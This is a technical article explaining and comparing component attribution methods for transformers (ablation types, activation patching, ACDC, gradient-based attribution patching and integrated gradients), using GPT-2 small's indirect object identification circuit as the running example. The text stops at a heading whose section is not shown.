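# Attribution methods for locating the components behind a neural network's behaviour, and how to compare them

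## Defining the behaviour, the components and the contrast

Component attribution scores the internal parts of a neural network by how much each contributes to a particular behaviour. Most of the work concerns language models, which take a stretch of text and assign a score to every possible next word. When such a model completes a sentence with the right name, some of its parts matter a great deal and many hardly at all, and attribution methods are used to tell them apart. Component attribution is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations with the aim of translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Feature attribution, for which LIME and SHAP are common tools, instead explains an output by scoring parts of the input.

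Someone who knows which parts of a model produce an error has a place to start repairing it, and may be able to predict what the model will do on unusual inputs. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, hoped that reverse engineering would also help explain safety problems in present models and anticipate those in future ones. But the many methods now available do not pick out the same parts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed that even one standard method gave different answers when they varied details of the set-up on which earlier papers differed. For an ordinary trained language model, nobody has the correct list of parts to check against, so a poor method can go unnoticed. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a common benchmark because researchers often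 compared new methods with old ones through ad hoc evaluations, which leave it unclear whether the newer method is better.

### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each containing an attention layer followed by a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which starts as the token vectors. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it applies a linear projection to it, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its result. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable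 it is as the next token.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head moves information between token positions. It takes a weighted mixture of the stream's contents at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" the positions it gives large weights. The outputs of the heads in a layer add up, so it makes sense to score each head individually. An MLP block works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of this research, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

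The model can therefore be treated as a graph. Its nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, together with the input and the output. An edge carries one node's output into another's input. A head in layer 3 can connect directly to a head in layer 9 because the stream is a sum, so the earlier head's output reaches the later one as a separate term. An experimenter can therefore change one term of a node's input without changing the rest. Elhage and colleagues describe the connection between two nodes by "virtual weights", the product of the earlier node's output weights and the later node's input weights. A head has three inputs (the query and the key, which together set its attention weights, and the value, which supplies what it copies). GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges if one counts these inputs separately.

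A circuit is the subset of a model's nodes or edges that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. If the model is a graph G = (V, E), the circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka ask that the circuit be minimal, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers typically test whether the subset is sufficient for the behaviour, without claiming it is the smallest one.

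### Indirect object identification

The most studied example, indirect object identification (IOI), comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". John, whose name occurs twice, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object. The task suits experiments because the answer is a single token and the names, places and objects can vary while the sentence frame stays fixed.

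A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together do something close to this. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the prompt, where it makes the later Name Mover Heads attend less to John. The Name Mover Heads attend mainly to Mary and copy her name to the output. The 26 heads also include supporting heads and two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right answer.

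The account was of some use in predicting the model's errors. If the model relies on repetition to rule John out, repeating Mary's name as well should make it choose John more often. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned the indirect object a second time, the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the subject rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra mention of the subject instead, the share was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

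### Four choices that come before any measurement

The question "Which components produce the IOI behaviour?" has an answer only after the experimenter specifies the prompts, the counterfactual input, the output metric and the value that replaces a removed component's activation.

The prompts set the scope of the result, so a circuit found on 15 sentence templates, as in Wang and colleagues' study, is evidence only about similar sentences. The model should also be able to do the task, and its measured accuracy depends on how its answers are scored. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of Wang and colleagues' examples. Mueller and colleagues, who let the model generate its answer freely, report 92% on their own prompts, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7%. The figures probably differ because the sentences differ and some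 scoring is stricter, since ranking "Mary" above "John" is easier than ranking it above the whole vocabulary.

A counterfactual input is a prompt that differs from the original in the one respect that changes the answer under study. In the running example, it could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". Nearly everything else stays the same, including the language, the mention of a store and the need for a name as the answer. Components that respond only to these shared features behave alike on both prompts, so comparing the prompts leaves those components out.

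The output metric turns the model's behaviour into a number. The usual choice is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual answer. The following example uses invented logits.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 11.6 | 15.0 | −3.4 |
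| Original prompt, one head ablated | 14.0 | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Original prompt, every name raised by 2 | 17.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 |

A difference of 3.5 means that the model assigns Mary e^3.5, or about 33, times the probability of John. Ablating the head lowers the difference to 1.5 and the ratio to about 4.5, so the head's effect is 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. The last row shows why Zhang and Nanda prefer this metric. A head that raises the logits of all names equally helps the model produce a name but not choose between Mary and John, and the subtraction cancels its effect. The sign is a convention. Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, but the sign cancels when one difference is divided by another. In GPT-2 small, the mean logit difference on real IOI prompts is 3.56.

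Probability cannot fall below zero, so it can fail to reveal heads that work against the right answer, although it seems a more natural metric than the logit difference. In one experiment by Zhang and Nanda, the counterfactual prompt left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. Such a head could then lower the probability by at most 0.03, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation between heads, so the probability metric identified only one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads, while the logit difference identified both.

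### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Ablating a component means replacing its activation, the vector it produces, with a value that carries no information about the original input. To run a circuit alone, the experimenter ablates everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains.

There are three common replacement values. Suppose, to simplify, that one number in a head's output is 6 whenever a name occurs twice and 2 whenever no name does. On any IOI prompt it is 6. Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value that the head produces on neither kind of prompt. Mean ablation sets it to the average over some reference set of prompts. If that set consists of IOI prompts, the average is 6 and nothing has happened; if it consists of prompts with three different names, the average is 2 and the information is gone. Counterfactual ablation takes the value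 from a run on the counterfactual input paired with the prompt, which gives 2 if that input has no repeated name. (A further option, optimal ablation, learns the replacement by training.)

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may depend on the average activation as a kind of constant. Zero ablation also gave noisy results in their experiments. They instead used means over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name is duplicated. They averaged only within a template, so that a given position always held the same part of speech. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, still offers zero ablation for cases with no contrasting pair of inputs, with a warning that it puts the model outside its normal range of activations.

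Zhang and Nanda have some evidence on how much this matters, from a related practice that adds random noise to the vector of the second "John". On ordinary prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the indirect object an average attention of 0.58. When the experimenters swapped in the other name, the heads kept this pattern with the roles of the names exchanged. With noise, the heads gave 0.26 to the indirect object and 0.21 to the subject. The noise removed the information but also disturbed the mechanism under study. This supports using counterfactual values, each of which the network does produce on some input, although a run that mixes activations from two prompts may still be unlike any natural run.

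### How the counterfactual changes the question

Counterfactual ablation finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but it will not reveal a component whose role is to indicate that the answer must be a country.

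Wang and colleagues varied several features of the IOI prompt separately. They took the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads from a second prompt, inserted them into the run on the original prompt, and measured the logit difference again. The values below are their averages, shown with the matching versions of the running example.

| Names in the second prompt | Its right answer | What differs from the original | Logit difference, Mary minus John |
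|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Mary | nothing | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Alice | the names | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | which name is repeated | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | Mary | the place of the repeated name | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Alice | the names and the place | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | John | which name is repeated, and its place | −3.16 |

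In the fourth row, the second prompt has the same right answer as the original, yet its activations make the model favour John. The S-Inhibition Heads evidently pass on two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that 2.31 × (position) + 0.99 × (name) approximates all six values, where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reverse, and the name variable is 0 for an unrelated name. The mean error was 7% of the baseline. The measured effect of these heads therefore ranges from about 1 to nearly 7 logits, depending on the counterfactual, and an experimenter who used only the last row would not learn that the position signal has the larger effect.

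The choice of counterfactual prompt can also change how components rank. Zhang and Nanda ran GPT-2 small on a counterfactual prompt, restored one head at a time to its original activation (a form of activation patching), and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They measured effects by the logit difference. When the counterfactual replaced the second "John" with "Mary", they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and one of the three Name Mover Heads. When it replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, they detected all three Name Mover Heads and none of the S-Inhibition Heads. This is probably because the random names remove "Mary" from the first clause, so even after an S-Inhibition Head is restored, a later head has no "Mary" to copy.

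The same label can refer to different counterfactuals. Wang and colleagues use "ABC" for sentences in which three random names replace all the originals. In the circuit track of the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, "ABC" keeps Mary and John in the first clause and changes only the giver, as in "Bob gave an apple to", which removes only the repetition. Neither version has a right answer, so Wang and colleagues still measure the indirect object against the original subject. Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual largely defines the task, and they fix the pairing of prompts to test every method on the same pairs. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow contrasts for finding components and wide ones, which vary everything the hypothesis mentions, for confirming a circuit.

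### Granularity, and why the output is an ordering

The remaining choice is how finely to divide the network. The coarsest useful units are whole layers, but the usual nodes are heads and MLP blocks. Edges, the connections between nodes, give more information than nodes alone. For example, head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B strengthens the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the activations of whole nodes cannot distinguish these two cases, but intervening on single connections can. However, using edges increases the number of components from 156 heads and MLP blocks to 32,491 edges.

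Attribution methods can also score the neurons inside a node, where a neuron, as Mueller and colleagues define it, is any single dimension of an activation vector. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a high score for one of them explains little. Some researchers therefore score the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large set, in the hope that each direction has one meaning. Any of these units can be split further by token position. The IOI circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues count each head only at the position where it acts, which makes the circuit 1.1% of all head-position pairs. To compare circuit sizes across these schemes, Mueller and colleagues convert every unit to edges. A node counts as all its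 outgoing edges, and one of a node's *d* neurons counts as 1/*d* of them.

An attribution method can only identify components that the experimenter chose to include. Wang and colleagues scored only attention heads. When they knocked out the MLP blocks one at a time, only the first seemed to matter much. But when they knocked out all the others together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so those blocks do something for IOI that a circuit of heads does not describe.

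Whatever the units, most methods give each one a score, and the circuit consists of the units that score above a chosen threshold. That choice is often arbitrary. Wang and colleagues included eight backup heads in their circuit using a 2% threshold, which they called arbitrary. If two methods use different thresholds, a comparison of their circuits reflects the choice of threshold as well as the quality of the scores. Ranking the units by score avoids this problem, because one can take the same number of top-ranked units from each method, repeat this for many sizes, and see which method's units preserve more of the behaviour.

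An ordering still needs a rule for components that work against the answer. Suppose ablating four heads one at a time changes a logit difference of 3.5 to 1.5, 2.7, 3.4 and 4.4, so that their effects are 2.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.9. The fourth head ranks last by signed value but second by absolute value. The signed order suits a researcher looking for the parts that help the model reach the right answer, while the absolute order is better for describing everything the model does on the task.

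## Measuring each component's effect by swapping activations

The most direct way to learn what a component contributes is to change its activation and measure the output again. In activation patching, the new value comes from a run of the same model on another prompt. The experimenter first runs the model on the original prompt and on the counterfactual prompt, saving every activation. They then run the model on one of the two prompts again, replacing the chosen component's activation with the one saved from the other prompt. The model computes everything after that component as usual. The experimenter measures the output and repeats this last run for each component of interest.

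### Removing and restoring a component

The swap can go in either direction. Write x for the original prompt, x′ for the counterfactual prompt, h for the component's activation and Y for the logit difference, Mary minus John. Y(x; h ← h(x′)) is then the logit difference when the model runs on the original prompt with the component's counterfactual activation inserted. The two effects are:

removal effect = Y(x) − Y(x; h ← h(x′))

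restoration effect = Y(x′; h ← h(x)) − Y(x′)

The removal effect measures necessity, or how much of the behaviour disappears when this component alone loses its information about the original prompt. It is counterfactual ablation applied to a single component, and many papers call it noising. The restoration effect, usually called denoising, measures sufficiency, or how much of the behaviour returns when this component alone gets its original activation back. Papers that borrow from the statistics of causal mediation call the removal effect the natural indirect effect (NIE) and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect (PIE).

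In the invented example used earlier, ablating one head lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.5, so the head's removal effect is 2.0. If restoring the same head in the counterfactual run raises the logit difference only from −3.4 to −2.9, its restoration effect is 0.5. Both measurements are correct, and they differ because the head has a larger effect when the other components are in their original state.

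A component can have a large restoration effect even when the behaviour also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompts are random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's work on the original prompt. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing from the neuron's input. Restoration effects alone would therefore identify only the neuron, whereas removal effects show that the head matters too.

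Each measurement takes one forward pass (one complete run of the model) per prompt. Scoring C components on N prompts takes C × N patched runs, plus 2N runs to save the activations. With 100 prompts, scoring the 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 14,400 patched runs, and scoring its 32,491 edges takes about 3.2 million. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, took 97 minutes to patch the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the slowest of their tasks. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that patching every edge took too much compute even in GPT-2 small, and proposed a gradient estimate that covers all edges in two forward passes and one backward pass.

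### ACDC, a greedy search over edges

Path patching scores a single edge from node i to node j by changing only the copy of i's output that enters j. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines the edge's effect in the same form as the removal effect above, with the activation along the edge in place of h.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which uses path patching to reduce the full graph to a circuit. ACDC uses KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of the full model and the reduced graph. For probabilities p and q, the KL divergence is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

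1. Start with the full graph, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the activation along the edge with its counterfactual value, while every edge removed so far keeps its counterfactual value too.
3. Compute the KL divergence again. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
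4. Go on to the next node until every edge has had its turn.

If a node loses all its outgoing edges, nothing that enters it can affect the output, so its incoming edges also fail the test and the search removes the whole branch. The search is greedy, since it never reconsiders an edge, and each test depends on the ones before it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the rule as a threshold on the edge's effect in the full model, but the published algorithm measures the rise from the current, partly reduced graph. An edge that is harmless to remove at the start may therefore be essential later.

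The algorithm tests each edge once, so it needs one forward pass per edge for each prompt. The number of passes therefore grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than task, which other researchers had already analysed by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model continues with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. This doesn't show that ACDC found the whole circuit, because covering every type of component takes far fewer edges than recovering every connection. The manual circuit is also an uncertain standard, since Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

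The result also depends on the threshold τ, which has no natural value. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, and Conmy and colleagues ran the algorithm over a range of thresholds. On IOI, ACDC never recovered the Negative Name Mover Heads when the metric was logit difference instead of KL divergence. These heads work against the right answer, so removing one raises the logit difference and does not count as a loss. KL divergence counts a change in either direction, but even then ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very small thresholds.

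### Why exact effects can give the wrong circuit

Swapping activations measures a component's effect exactly for the chosen prompts and metric, but a list of exact single-component effects can still leave out components that matter. Two small functions show this. In every function in the table, a and b are the activations of two components. Both equal 1 on the original input and 0 on the counterfactual, and so does the output. The effects of b are the same as those of a.

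| Output | Effect of removing a | Effect of restoring a | Effect of swapping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1 − max(0, 1) = 0 | max(1, 0) − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| min(a, b) | 1 − min(0, 1) = 1 | min(1, 0) − 0 = 0 | 1 |
| (a + b)/2 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 |

With the maximum, either component is enough, so removing one changes nothing and restoring one brings back the full output. A ranking by removal effect would therefore place a and b level with components that do nothing. With the minimum, the output needs both components, so removing either one changes it but restoring only one has no effect. The average is the only case of the three in which removal and restoration agree and the single effects add up to the joint effect. Heimersheim and Nanda call the maximum an OR gate and the minimum an AND gate. In a transformer, the OR gate resembles two heads that do the same job in parallel,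 and the AND gate resembles a later head that depends on an earlier one.

ACDC behaves differently on the maximum because its removals accumulate. It discards whichever edge it tests first, since the other still supplies a 1, and must then keep the second. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but contains only one of the two components, and which one depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues test later layers first and report one task where the order changed their results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in Pythia, a family of language models, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. When they repeated the search on a text-copying task, ACDC kept different edges, although the resulting circuits did the same computation. They give redundancy as an explanation. The model may therefore use an edge that ACDC leaves out.

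Since each direction finds components that the other misses, *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining them. This works for a single gate of either type, but it can fail when gates are nested, as in max(min(a, b), min(c, d)) with all four inputs equal to 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Removing a leaves c and d intact, so the output stays at 1. Restoring a alone leaves b at 0, so the output stays at 0. By symmetry, all four components score zero in both directions, although together they produce the whole output.

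### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Its IOI circuit includes backup heads, which contribute little while the Name Mover Heads work and more once those are removed. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating all the Name Mover Heads together and measuring which other heads then had a direct effect on the logit difference. They would have missed the backup heads if they had ranked heads one at a time. When later components make up for a removed one, researchers call it self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

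Self-repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups replace about 70% of the removed component's contribution. If a head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and its backups supply 1.4 when it is gone, removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. That effect is still detectable, but the head ranks below one that adds 0.8 and has no backup.

### Interactions between a component and the rest of the model

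Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive exactly how the removal and restoration effects differ:

removal effect = restoration effect + interaction

interaction = Y(x) − Y(x′; h ← h(x)) − Y(x; h ← h(x′)) + Y(x′)

For the invented head above, the interaction is 3.5 + 2.9 − 1.5 − 3.4 = 1.5, the difference between 2.0 and 0.5. The interaction is −1 for either input of the maximum and +1 for either input of the minimum. A positive interaction means that the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is in its original state, and a negative one means a smaller effect.

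The interaction arises because the residual stream carries the outputs of other components around the one under study. Patching changes what the component adds to the stream but not what goes around it, and later layers process the two together. If δ_h is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and δ_r the change in everything that bypasses it, then

interaction = δ_hᵀ H δ_r

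where H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. The interaction is therefore zero if the later layers respond linearly, and it tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations.

The experiments agree with the formula. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all heads by removal effect and by restoration effect, then measured the rank correlation between the two orders (1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones). On IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the counterfactual swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, it was 0.10, so a head's rank there depended about as much on the direction of the swap as on the head itself.

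Particular groups of heads rank differently by restoration and by removal. On 1,000 IOI prompts paired with three-name counterfactuals, the Name Mover Head L9H9 (layer 9, head 9) had the largest restoration effect of any head, 2.575. Its interaction was −2.281, so its removal effect was 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Four backup heads that behave like Name Mover Heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration and between 15th and 128th by removal.

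By contrast, the nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on where it occurred ranked lower by restoration (19th to 139th) than by removal (2nd to 26th). A circuit made of the top 26 heads would include all nine if the heads were ranked by removal, but only one if they were ranked by restoration.

A closer counterfactual makes the two rankings agree, but the ranking by removal effect then misses some heads. With swapped names, its top 26 heads omit four of those nine, including one that ranked second with the three-name prompts. A high correlation between the two directions is therefore not evidence that either ranking is complete.

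Components also interact, so the effect of removing two together is the sum of their individual effects plus an interaction term. A larger set has one such term for every subset of two or more members, which comes to about 67 million for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Single-head scores include none of these terms. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. When Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated the 118 heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 1.44 if the circuit was intact but rose by 1.08 if the circuit had already been ablated. Whether these heads help or harm depends on which other heads are active, so a single score for each head cannot describe their effect.

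The same measurements complicate the standard account of backup heads. If a head stands in for the Name Mover Heads, removing it should have a larger effect once they are gone. But for three of the four backups that behave like Name Mover Heads, the effect stayed nearly the same, so these three appear to contribute all the time. Another backup's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected, and one changed from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A negative interaction with the rest of the model is therefore not enough to identify a head as a backup for a particular group.

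### Pinning the components that could compensate

*Slaying the Hydra* offers a remedy from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the simple counterfactual test her throw had no effect. The remedy is to hold fixed a fact from the actual case, called a witness. Here the witness is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw.

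In a network, a witness is a component downstream of the one under study that the experimenter pins to its value from the starting run, so that it cannot react to the swap. If w stands for the witnesses' activations, the removal effect becomes

Y(x) − Y(x; h ← h(x′), w ← w(x))

In the example of partial self-repair, the backups contribute 0 while the head works and 1.4 when it is removed. Holding them fixed as witnesses at their original values prevents them from compensating, so the head's removal effect rises from 0.6 to the full 2.0. The restoration effect can be measured in the same way, with the witnesses held at their counterfactual values. Because nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average the score over many random choices of witnesses.

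On the IOI circuit this reversed the order of the two groups:

| Removal score | Name Mover Heads | Backup heads |
|---|---|---|
| Without witnesses | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Averaged over witnesses | 1.16 | 0.60 |

The reason to prefer the lower row is that it matches the roles Wang and colleagues assigned by hand. But this is one comparison in one circuit, and *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* casts some doubt on the roles themselves. The two papers also use different counterfactuals, so their effect sizes are not comparable. In *Slaying the Hydra*, only the second mention of the subject changes to a third name.

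Pinning also cannot help with every kind of redundancy. It stops a component from switching on in response to the swap, but in max(a, b), b is already at 1. Pinning b there leaves the effect of removing a at zero, and only removing a and b together reveals their role. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore score sets of components as well as single ones. Trying every set is impossible for models of any substantial size, and sampling sets takes many extra forward passes, so for larger models they train a ranking instead, using a method called JuntaLearner.

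The evidence that pinning leads to better circuits is weaker. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues trained rankings with and without witnesses, then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate how pinning affected the circuits' faithfulness, necessity and specificity. Pinning every eligible head lowered all three on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, although each estimated change was only about half its standard deviation. On Qwen3-1.7B, pinning raised specificity by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered necessity by 1.8 and faithfulness by 2.5. The default settings chosen for the three models pin no witnesses. Witnesses therefore did not improve the trained circuits on GPT-2 small, the model in which they put the Name Mover Heads back on top. These experiments used only attention heads as candidates and witnesses, so the MLP blocks could still compensate for a removed head.

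## Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching uses the gradient of the output metric to estimate the effects of all components at once. Neel Nanda described the method in 2022, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. The method avoids the most computation when the components are small, because there are more of them. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion neurons to test if each neuron is counted separately at each position.

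### A first-order estimate

The gradient of the logit difference Y with respect to an activation h is a vector of the same length as h. Each entry is the rate at which Y changes when the matching entry of h changes slightly and all later components respond as usual. If the experimenter moves h away from its original value by d, a Taylor expansion gives

Y(x; h ← h(x) + d) = Y(x) + dᵀ ∂Y/∂h + terms of second and higher order in d

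Attribution patching takes d to be the whole difference between the two prompts, h(x′) − h(x), and drops the higher-order terms:

Y(x; h ← h(x′)) − Y(x) ≈ (h(x′) − h(x))ᵀ ∂Y/∂h

The gradient comes from the run on the original prompt. The left side is the removal effect with its sign reversed. Suppose the invented head from earlier outputs (4, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 3) on the counterfactual, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The estimated change is −3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.2) = −1.9, close to the exact change of −2.0.

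The method takes little compute because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes the derivative of one number with respect to every activation in a single backward pass. For each prompt pair, the experimenter runs the model forward once on each prompt and backward once from the output on the original prompt. So 100 pairs need 200 forward and 100 backward passes, whether the experimenter is scoring 144 heads or several million neurons. To estimate restoration effects instead, the experimenter takes the gradient on the counterfactual prompt.

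The estimate is exact if Y is linear in h between the two values. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on how far the swap moves the activation and how nonlinear the later layers are over that range. Kramár and colleagues expect it to be more accurate for neurons and heads than for whole layers, where the swap is larger. A network has few layers, so exact patching of whole layers is usually feasible.

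### Scoring edges

Syed and colleagues applied the same approximation to every edge of the graph and named the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Write z_u for the output of node u and i_v for the input of a later node v. The score of the edge between them is

EAP(u → v) = (z_u(x′) − z_u(x))ᵀ ∂Y/∂i_v

The gradient is taken at the input of v, where the patched copy of u's output arrives. This input is a sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, so a small change to one of those outputs changes the sum by the same amount, whichever output it is. All the edges into v therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass computes that gradient for every v. After two forward passes and one backward pass, estimating the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small takes only one inner product.

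### How closely the estimates match exact effects

Syed and colleagues checked the estimates on the Docstring task, in which a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks completes the documentation of a Python function. Because the model is small, they could patch every edge to measure its exact effect. The estimated and exact effects were only weakly related, with an R² of 0.27 (a correlation of about 0.52).

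The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to suggest that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. This inference is doubtful. The slope of an ordinary least-squares fit equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here that ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02, so the estimates and the exact effects vary by about the same amount. A correlation of 0.52 is therefore enough to produce a slope near one half, even if the estimates are not generally too large. Even so, the expected effect of an edge chosen for its large estimate is only about half that estimate.

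Gradients clearly overestimated the effects of some edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation along one outlying edge from its original to its counterfactual value, the logit difference rose steeply and then levelled off, so the initial slope gave too large a change. The outliers they examined all started at the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an unusual input for the network.

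Estimates with errors this large can still rank components correctly. If four heads have exact effects of 2.0, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.9, and the estimates are 3.1, 1.5, 0.4 and −1.7, every estimate is badly wrong but the order is correct. Most edges also have almost no effect, so a method is useful if it separates the few large effects from the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the circuit found by hand had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. EAP also recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. This is limited evidence, because the hand-found circuits are themselves imperfect.

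The estimates can also help choose which components to patch exactly. Kramár and colleagues patch components one by one, starting with the largest estimate. Stopping after 500 edges of GPT-2 small takes 500 patched runs per prompt instead of 32,491. Exact patching then reveals any component whose estimate was too high, but it misses components whose estimates were too low for them to be patched. The most serious errors are therefore large effects estimated as small ones.

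### When the gradient is zero

Saturation produces such errors. Suppose a component's activation is a single number x and the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until x = 1 and is flat from there on. The original value is 2 and the counterfactual value is 0. Replacing the original value with the counterfactual changes the output from 1 to 0, so the exact effect is −1. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0, and attribution patching would rank this component with those that have no effect.

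Integrated gradients, a method first used to score a network's inputs, avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path between the two values. With five steps, the path from 0 to 2 has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the estimate is −2 × 0.4 = −0.8.

| Where the gradient is taken | Average gradient | Estimated change |
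|---|---|---|
| Original value only | 0 | 0 |
| Both end points | 0.5 | −1 |
| Five steps | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| 25 steps | 0.48 | −0.96 |
| The whole path | 0.5 | −1 |

The estimate from the whole path is exact because integrating a derivative recovers the change in the function. The estimate from the end points is also exact here, but only because the bend lies halfway between them. For min(x, 0.5), the exact change is −0.5, while the estimate is still −1 from the end points and −0.4 from five steps.

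The choice of metric can cause the same failure for every component. KL divergence, ACDC's usual metric, is at its minimum of zero when the model is unpatched, so all its gradients are zero there and EAP gives every edge a score of zero. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference.

### Two forms of EAP-IG

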